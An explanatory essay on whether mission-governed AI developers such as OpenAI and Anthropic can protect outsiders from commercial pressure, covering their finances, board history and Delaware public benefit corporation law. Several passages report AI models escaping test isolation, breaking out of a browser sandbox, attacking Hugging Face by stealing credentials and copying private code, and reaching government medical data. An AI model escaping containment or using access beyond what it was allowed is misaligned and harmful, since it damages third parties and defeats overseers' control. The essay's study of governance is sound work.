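# Can a mission-governed AI developer protect people outside the company from commercial pressure, and what governance would help?

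## Who the outside beneficiaries are and why they need protecting

A mission-governed AI developer is a company whose founding documents state a public purpose and give some person or body the power to uphold it. The two main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a safety policy written to satisfy regulators, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a very similar sentence on its website: "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

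Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares these sentences and the legal forms behind them. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, so Google DeepMind has a mission but falls outside the definition above. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built more elaborate legal structures. Lévesque doubts that this matters much, because she thinks all three companies end up resolving any tension with their missions in favour of financial interest. That is a strong claim, best tested against particular decisions.

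On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during testing the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. The model also found and used two previously unreported flaws in widely used browser software. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them good enough.

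Few people take part in a decision like this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own procedure for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go or no-go decision. A Safety and Security Committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. (OpenAI wrote this in April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's later restructuring, notes that the text still describes the old corporate structure.)

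The effects reach many more people, none of whom has a part in the procedure. Selected organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI warned these customers that its new safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The effects also reach everyone who depends on a browser, a bank or a hospital whose software Astra could help somebody attack or repair.

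Less than four weeks later, OpenAI declined to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed internal safety tests. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company confirmed this a day before its annual developer conference, which was a bad time for it commercially. Outsiders may well have benefited from that decision, but they had no more part in it than in the earlier one.

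### Users, non-users and future generations

Non-party beneficiaries are the people a mission exists to serve who have no part in the agreements that govern the company. They fall into three groups whose positions are quite different.

Users have a service contract with the developer, usually on terms the developer wrote. It entitles them to use the model but gives them no say in who runs the company or when the next model comes out.

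Non-users have no contract with an AI developer and no say in what it does, which can leave them badly exposed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 AI agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code, in a weekend-long attack of more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. Hugging Face was exposed whether or not it was an OpenAI customer. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in a separate incident OpenAI's agents reached Australian government medical data, and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Anyone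 whose details were in that data had even less information than Hugging Face did.

Future generations cannot speak at all. "All of humanity" and "long-term benefit" presumably include them, though neither company's mission sentence mentions people not yet born. The working definitions of harm also fit them badly. The only figures in the definition of serious risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". The *Preparedness Framework* tracks only dangers that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". That would include a permanent catastrophe, but probably not the sort of harm one generation tends to leave to the next, which is slow and which people could in principle undo but don't.

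These groups overlap, and their interests can conflict. The same person is a user at work and a non-user when an attack closes the local hospital. Astra's safety checks slow users down, partly to protect people who have never opened ChatGPT. But delaying a release is not always in outsiders' interest. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra to businesses at first so that they could address their vulnerabilities. When a bank repairs its systems, its customers are safer even if they have never heard of the model. Whoever looks after outsiders therefore has to weigh the harm that could come from either delaying a release or going ahead with it.

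### Who a company answers to

A shareholder, or stockholder, owns part of a company. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and supervises the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone else or for a stated purpose.

Anthropic explains in an account of its own governance that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary corporation. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether directors may put customers or the public ahead of shareholders, but Anthropic argues that the answer hardly matters in practice, because every important mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests.

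Some legal forms change part of this arrangement:

- A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn more than it spends, but it cannot pay the surplus out to the people who control it.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate.
- A purpose trust holds property, which can include shares, in order to serve a purpose. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries, who can take a bad trustee to court. A purpose trust has none, so somebody else has to be able to do it.

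OpenAI puts a PBC under the control of a nonprofit. Anthropic is a PBC in which a purpose trust elects most of the directors.

### Why outsiders cannot look after themselves

Outsiders have no vote in the company. They could buy shares when these are on sale, but each share carries a vote, so influence depends on how much a person can invest, and the people a bad release would hurt most are generally not the wealthiest investors.

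Users have some influence because they can leave, but only over things they notice, and they can push a company in the wrong direction. Jackson reports that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Their threat to leave penalized OpenAI for being cautious. Non-users have no subscription to cancel, and future generations will have to live with whatever earlier people built.

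Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure helps explain why users can't simply rely on contract, the remaining option, to get the protection they want. Hansmann, a legal scholar, set out the theory in 1980, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls it the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. It starts from a buyer or donor who cannot check what they are getting. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of a donor paying for famine relief in a foreign country and a family paying for nursing care. A for-profit provider could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. The managers of a nonprofit cannot take the difference home, so they have less reason to cheat, and the buyer or donor has more reason to trust them.

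Astra's users are in a position similar to the family's. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber misuse tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Subscribers can't check that figure, and they can't learn from using the product how the model behaves when someone else tries to misuse it.

It is less clear how far the theory applies to AI developers. Replying to critics, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits funded by selling services than for those funded by donations, and AI developers sell services. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) adds that buyers now have far more information, such as university rankings, and that dental practices are mostly for-profit even though patients can hardly judge the work. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are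 not generally more trustworthy than for-profits.

The theory also has a gap that matters more here than any of these objections. Hansmann's donors pay for famine relief because they care about the hungry, who are outside the deal. An AI developer gets most of its money from customers who want a good model and investors who want a return. A nonprofit parent may weaken the motive to shortchange outsiders, but the theory does not identify anyone who pays on the outsiders' behalf and wants to know what they got.

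For non-users the trouble is simpler: there is no contract in which to bargain. Economists call the result an external cost, a cost that a deal between two parties imposes on a third who did not agree to it. Anthropic gives factory pollution and the risks that banks create for the financial system as examples, and notes that there are external benefits too, such as the gains to society from education. It argues that the larger these effects are, the less the default rules of corporate governance will serve the general public, and it expects AI's effects to be larger than any before. (Anthropic also counts customers among those able to negotiate for themselves. That seems fair for a bank buying thousands of licences, and optimistic for one person with a ChatGPT subscription.)

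Suppose, for illustration, that another month of safety work would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and remove a 3% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is 0.03 × $1 billion, or $30 million, so the month is worth taking, ignoring what customers lose by waiting. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $3 million, and on money alone it does better by $17 million to release now. More generally, let *p* be the probability of the accident, *H* the harm, *s* the share of the harm that the developer will have to pay for, and *C* the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile for everyone taken together when *pH* > *C*, but for the developer only when *spH* > *C*. When *s* is small, many releases that are worse than waiting for everyone taken together are still profitable for the developer.

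### Why not leave it to the law?

One response is that company boards are the wrong place to solve this problem. Liability law could raise *s* by making developers pay for the harm they do, and regulation could forbid any release for which *p* is too high. Neither approach relies on directors' good intentions.

Jackson bases his case for regulation on the decision that reflects best on OpenAI, scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks the company was right and deserves credit, but he finds it "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether its own model is safe enough, since there is always money in having the best model on the market. A careful board also restrains only its own company. If OpenAI waits, Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and companies further behind have every incentive to rush. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may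 release them.

The point about rivals is hard to answer, and no design for a single company's board will answer it. But the law also has gaps. Liability comes after the harm, and people who are not yet born cannot sue. A company cannot pay out more than it has, its shareholders lose no more than they put in, and a claimant has to show which model caused the damage.

Requiring approval before release would not have protected Hugging Face either, because the models that attacked it were still in testing and the decisions that mattered were made inside OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". To intervene, a regulator would have needed to be monitoring the company's test servers that week.

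Existing law relies on the companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for the most capable models, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI wrote that document. Its only commitment on outside experts is that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from them. Better laws could close some of these gaps, and would probably do more for outsiders than any change to a board. Until such laws exist, and in internal decisions that they reach late or never, much of outsiders' protection depends on whether someone in or near the company counts *pH* in full, regardless of *s*.

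### Five questions to ask of any guardian

Call that someone a guardian. It might be a director, a trustee, a committee, an outside reviewer or a state official. The same questions apply to all of them:

1. **Who chooses the guardian?** If the people under supervision do the choosing, they can choose someone agreeable.
2. **What can the guardian see?** An OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were communicating across environments that should have isolated them, two months before the company disclosed the attack. A guardian who hears about such a thing in July can do very little about it.
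3. **What can the guardian stop?** This could be a release, a training run or an internal test. It could also be nothing.
4. **Who can remove the guardian?** Taking away the guardian's powers, or its budget, comes to much the same thing.
5. **Who can enforce the guardian's duty?** A guardian may simply fail to act, and then it matters whether anybody has the right to make it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group sees extensive information, including the test reports for every release that the *Preparedness Framework* covers, but it can only make recommendations, and leadership may decide without it. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whom to reappoint. If the group does its job badly, an employee can raise a concern, which OpenAI investigates. This procedure gives a subscriber or an engineer at Hugging Face no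 way to force a second review if they think the group has misjudged a model.

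## How commercial pressure reaches the people who decide

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model and also runs a company that spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the adjusted operating loss also grew, to $10.9 billion, citing documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. That figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

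Commercial pressure is any push for revenue, speed or a higher valuation from investors, lenders, partners, customers, rivals or staff who hold shares. Financially, a developer gains by waiting only when the part of the expected harm it will have to pay for (*spH*) exceeds the cost of waiting (*C*). Most commercial pressure works by raising *C*, so it can affect a decision even if nobody demands a release from a director.

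### Investors and lenders

A company that loses money has to keep persuading investors to put in more, and this can change decisions that its leaders once presented as matters of principle. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and vowed to use it only as a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the company said advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of its annualised revenue. Advertisements are much less serious than a dangerous release, and they help pay for free access, but the reversal is easy to see because Altman had stated his position publicly.

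Anthropic's finances are much stronger. Dina puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its operating loss at $567 million. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company went public in November 2026 and expects to net about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

The new shareholders cannot replace most of Anthropic's board, but they can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation (PBC). If they do, every visible sacrifice for the mission could mean that the next share sale raises a little less and the staff's shares are worth less.

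Lenders can attach conditions more directly. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, half of which was used up when it bought shares in November. Google may defer some of the financing if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, so a safety delay that reduced Anthropic's growth for a quarter could also deprive it of a source of funds. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. Outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing them, because *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published. The Broadcom notes are loans that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment, and the interest rate is 13% on notes issued during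 what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

### Computing contracts

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments in its filing of 10 November, most of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Zinner sets out the terms of four large contracts:

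| Supplier | Commitment | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion minimum | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion minimum | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion minimum | May 2033 | The same for Microsoft, plus cancelling capacity that never arrives |
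| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

The first three contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers. The $70.7 billion averages $5.9 billion a month, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month. At that rate, its revenue would not quite cover these commitments, even without counting staff costs.

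Anthropic's financial position is better than its total commitments suggest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional or open to termination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted about $131 billion in cash before the public offering. With the new $117 billion, that would cover more than half of the commitments through 2030 even if Anthropic sold nothing.

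Anthropic could therefore delay a model for a month, and probably for several, without missing a payment. The contracts would strain its finances if growth stalled for a year or two, because the commitments rise to an average of around $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. This pressure probably affects any single release less than it affects plans that assume releases will continue.

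Some of the suppliers also own stock in Anthropic. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, so Amazon profits from Anthropic's valuation as well as from what Anthropic pays it. Both suppliers hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". The suppliers' contracts give them more leverage than their shares do, but Zinner points out that having such leverage does not show that a supplier has used it to press Anthropic.

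OpenAI has a similar tie to Microsoft. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the new company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later share sales will have diluted Microsoft's stake.

### Customers and rivals

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic concludes in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Anthropic says more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in a year, so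 few of them can dictate terms alone. The danger is that many will leave at once if a rival releases something better.

Something like this has already happened in both directions. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on quarterly revenue for the first time. It responded with new models, a bigger push into AI agents and what Dina, citing Bloomberg, calls aggressive price cuts. In the third quarter, OpenAI's growth recovered, while Anthropic's fell from 144% to about 47%. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slowdown to customers disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had less than four weeks to affect the quarter, because it came out on 3 September. Still, the executives who delayed its release for safety work knew OpenAI was behind.

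Competition can also put pressure on a company that has plenty of money. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If the directors already believe this, they have a reason to move fast even when no investor asks them to.

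### Staff, Microsoft and the removal of Sam Altman

Staff who own shares in a developer gain when its valuation rises, and the developer cannot easily replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used that leverage against its board.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman because it belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the whole enterprise. Investors had no vote on the board's members, and that included Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion after ChatGPT's success. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned the same day. The board's public explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid".

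Over the weekend Altman's supporters negotiated for his return. The board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal. Altman came back, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the fourth, Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft later received a nonvoting observer's seat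 on the board.

The employees had money at stake because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale that would let them cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to him, or had lost confidence in a board that had told them very little. We can't tell from a list of signatures how much each motive mattered.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, credits Altman's return to Microsoft, as both investor and supplier, and to an "irreplaceable labor force". No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors, but they could not make anyone work for the chief executive they chose, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for staff to leave. The letter alleged that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft's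 offer weakened the mission-based reason for standing firm, because if all the staff had moved there, the same people would have built the same technology in a company with no board charged with protecting a mission.

A rival reading is that the directors failed because they explained themselves badly. They published no example of Altman's lack of candour, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Even Shear, whom they had appointed, criticised how they had handled it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. If the directors had published this on the first day, some staff might have hesitated. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product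 safety or the pace of development. If so, the episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release.

Better communication might have changed the result. But if a board has about four days to win over hundreds of employees with shares and the company's largest investor, its power depends on their consent. Altman didn't have to make a similar case, because the harm of losing him was obvious to everyone.

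### Directors' own business interests

Directors and executives can also have money in companies that trade with the developer. Evidence about OpenAI came out in 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the company's first year after restructuring, puts together the main items:

- Altman holds more than $2 billion of stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.
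- Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract in late 2025.
- Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion energy company, is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from it.
- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

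The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

The critics' charge of a pattern of self-dealing is stronger than the list supports. A stake creates a conflict of interest, but whether it led to a bad decision depends on who negotiated the contract, whether the people with stakes stayed out of it, and whether the price was fair. OpenAI's answer to the general charge dates from 2024, when Taylor told the Wall Street Journal that Altman had consistently followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments.

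But even a fairly priced contract can affect people outside the company. A director who owns part of a chip or energy supplier benefits when OpenAI grows faster and buys more. If a safety committee then proposes a long pause in training, that director has a personal financial reason to oppose it. Conflict policies usually cover votes on particular contracts, so they would probably not apply to a vote on the pace of development. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if those with an interest step aside, few people are left to decide.

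### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies with social aims gradually turn into ordinary profit-seekers. They argue that this can happen even when shareholders aren't greedy. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if it behaves responsibly and $110 if it doesn't, and that behaving badly costs outsiders $30 a share. A shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to others as a 50-cent loss to herself would vote against behaving badly, because she would gain $10 but count the harm as a $15 loss.

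Now a bidder who plans to behave badly offers $105 a share, and can later force holdouts to sell for $100. If our shareholder owns 1,000 of the company's 100 million shares, accepting the offer gets her an extra $5,000, and refusing would almost certainly not stop the bid. So she and the others sell, and the company does what most of its owners would have voted against.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely blocked this route, because a buyer of ordinary shares cannot take control of either board. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, thinks such designs fail to contain the profit motive anyway. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded just after Altman's return that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and that creative structures would struggle to do so.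 The events of November 2023 support him on executives in particular. The OpenAI board lost to people whose labour and computers it could not do without, whereas Hart and Zingales's account concerns who owns the shares.

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the same tension from the investors' side. Both companies raise billions from people who want a profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to give up. Fried and Reiter think the resulting conflict may be unmanageable. If they are right, a company could drift from its mission or end up in an open fight between its investors and those individuals.

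### Do different structures lead to the same conduct?

In a comparison published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, Lévesque tests for amoral drift at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures. She finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

The word "any" is too strong. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. Anthropic got into a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Claude, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) listed the resulting court case among the things prospective investors had to consider. Lévesque could reply that both decisions also served the companies' longer-term interests, since releasing a model that has failed its safety tests invites lawsuits and a reputation for caution can attract customers. That may be true, but if every costly decision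 counts as good business, no conduct could show that a mission had made a difference.

Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of structure. They compete for the same customers and staff, so if they behave similarly, their structures may have no effect, or competition may mostly hide it. OpenAI's history is better evidence for Lévesque's view than the comparison between companies. OpenAI created its capped-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital that a nonprofit could not, and restructured again in 2025 while investors waited for the change. In both cases the need for money changed the structure that was meant to protect against commercial pressure.

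Lévesque's announcement of the work, *Coming Soon* (2026), makes the narrower claim that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. The evidence supports this narrower claim well.

### When revenue serves the mission

Revenue can threaten a company's mission, but the companies see it as a means of pursuing that mission. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it listed safety research and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, first among the uses of the money. Researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and those models are expensive. A successful company also has influence. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Officials are more likely to listen to a leading developer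 than to one that has stopped competing. If a careful company does stop competing, people outside it are still exposed to whatever its rivals release.

This is all reasonable, so a director can approve a profitable release without betraying anyone. But money raised for safety also pays for faster development. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development of future models, four times what it spent on serving customers. Some of that research makes models safer, but much of it makes them more capable, which gives safety researchers more work to do.

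The argument that the mission needs revenue is strongest for a company that is short of money. OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, has a fairly strong case that it must sell to survive and do any good at all. Anthropic has enough cash to meet its commitments for several years, so if its directors turn down a costly precaution, they will have a harder time arguing that the mission needed the revenue.

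## Directors' legal duties toward people who are not shareholders

Whether a director who turns down a costly precaution has done anything wrong depends on the company's certificate of incorporation, also called its charter, and on the state law behind it. A charter can put directors under one of three rules:

- Under a shareholder-first rule, directors must aim at the company's value to its shareholders. They may help other people only as a means to that end. This is the default for an ordinary Delaware corporation.
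- Under a balancing rule, directors must weigh shareholders' money against other interests. This is the rule for a public benefit corporation (PBC), so it covers Anthropic and most of what OpenAI does.
- Under a mission-only rule, directors must leave shareholders' money out of account. OpenAI accepted this rule for safety and security decisions in its October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

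The list runs from least to most protective of outsiders. But the first two rules differ less in practice than they appear to, and the effect of the third depends heavily on who applies it.

### Shareholders first

Nathan Cook, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, restated the ordinary rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, who own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. They may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end".

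Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, explains in *Restoration* (2020) that directors may act for workers, customers or the public as long as there is some rationally related benefit to shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts also do not second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no personal interest in the outcome. The board of an ordinary company could therefore hold back a dangerous model for a month on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a court would almost certainly uphold that decision.

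Directors lose this freedom to protect other people when they sell the company for cash. Strine illustrates this with the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision about Revlon, the cosmetics company. Revlon's board had encouraged shareholders to exchange some of their shares for notes, a form of debt, and had told them that the independent directors would protect the notes' value. Weeks later, in the last stages of a bidding contest, the directors favoured a bidder who would protect that value. The court held that they had breached their duty of loyalty. Treating noteholders well can normally benefit shareholders later, because the company will want to borrow again, but shareholders who have been paid off in cash no longer have a stake in the company. Directors in this position have to seek the best price. For an AI developer under the shareholder-first rule, that could mean selling a dangerous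 model to the highest bidder, however careless the bidder was.

### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders as such. Student lending and Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" both qualify. A purpose that covers all of humanity can support nearly any decision, and Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) warns that a vague or aspirational purpose makes it harder to show whom the directors considered and why.

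Under the main duty, in section 365(a), the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform's staff and customers were plainly among the people materially affected. Future generations fit more easily under the public benefit, at least at Anthropic, whose charter mentions the long term. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so a board could count harm to outsiders almost in full or count very little of it.

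Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions do not give a director "any duty to any person" on account of that person's interest in the benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Directors must weigh outsiders' interests, but they owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. If they ignore Hugging Face's interests, Hugging Face cannot sue them for failing to weigh those interests, although shareholders with a large enough stake can (section 367).

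Even those shareholders would find it hard to prove that a director breached her duties. Section 365(b) treats a director as having met them if her decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), who both practise at a Delaware law firm, describe this in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* as a business judgment rule written into statute.

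Section 365(c) adds two protections for directors that matter for AI developers. First, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares would gain a great deal from a release can therefore usually vote for it and still count as disinterested. Second, if directors without a conflict fail to balance at all, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the provisions that let a company shield its directors from damages and pay their legal costs.

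The second protection applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so a developer could write its charter to make directors risk their own money if they neglect outsiders.

### The first court test

MPower Financing is a public benefit corporation (PBC) that lends to international students. At the start of 2025, it was short of cash and about to breach the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares, which would raise their stake to about 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021.

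The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The company's chief executive and its outside lawyer both recommended a shareholder vote, and investors with more than half the stock asked for one. The committee approved the deal without a vote. Some shareholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

Cook dismissed the case on 29 July 2026. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price in a sale of control, because a duty to look only at price would contradict the duty to balance. The ruling benefits outsiders because an AI developer's directors could now accept a lower bid from a buyer they trusted to handle dangerous models carefully, which Revlon would have ruled out.

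The rest of the decision offers outsiders much less. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, so they had to allege that it was uninformed or that the deal was a pure waste of the company's assets. Cook decided that an allegation that the committee was uninformed had to address all three interests in the balance, but the complaint addressed only price. The shareholders later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they had not put this in their complaint and had no facts to support it. As Cooley points out, MPower won because of this gap in the complaint, without having to show that anyone had balanced the interests. The students the company exists to serve had no part in the case.

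Cook left open whether courts should examine more closely how a PBC's directors balance the three interests when control of the company changes. Releasing a model does not change who controls the company, so stricter review of control changes would probably not apply to the decisions that matter most to outsiders.

### How a company drops the duty

Delaware used to make it difficult for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the original rule, described in Mondaq's *Public Benefit Corporations Open for Business in Delaware*, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of every class of its stock to give up the status or change its stated benefits. Cooley reports that in 2020 the state removed the special vote for both becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one, along with dissenting shareholders' right to be paid a court-determined value for their shares.

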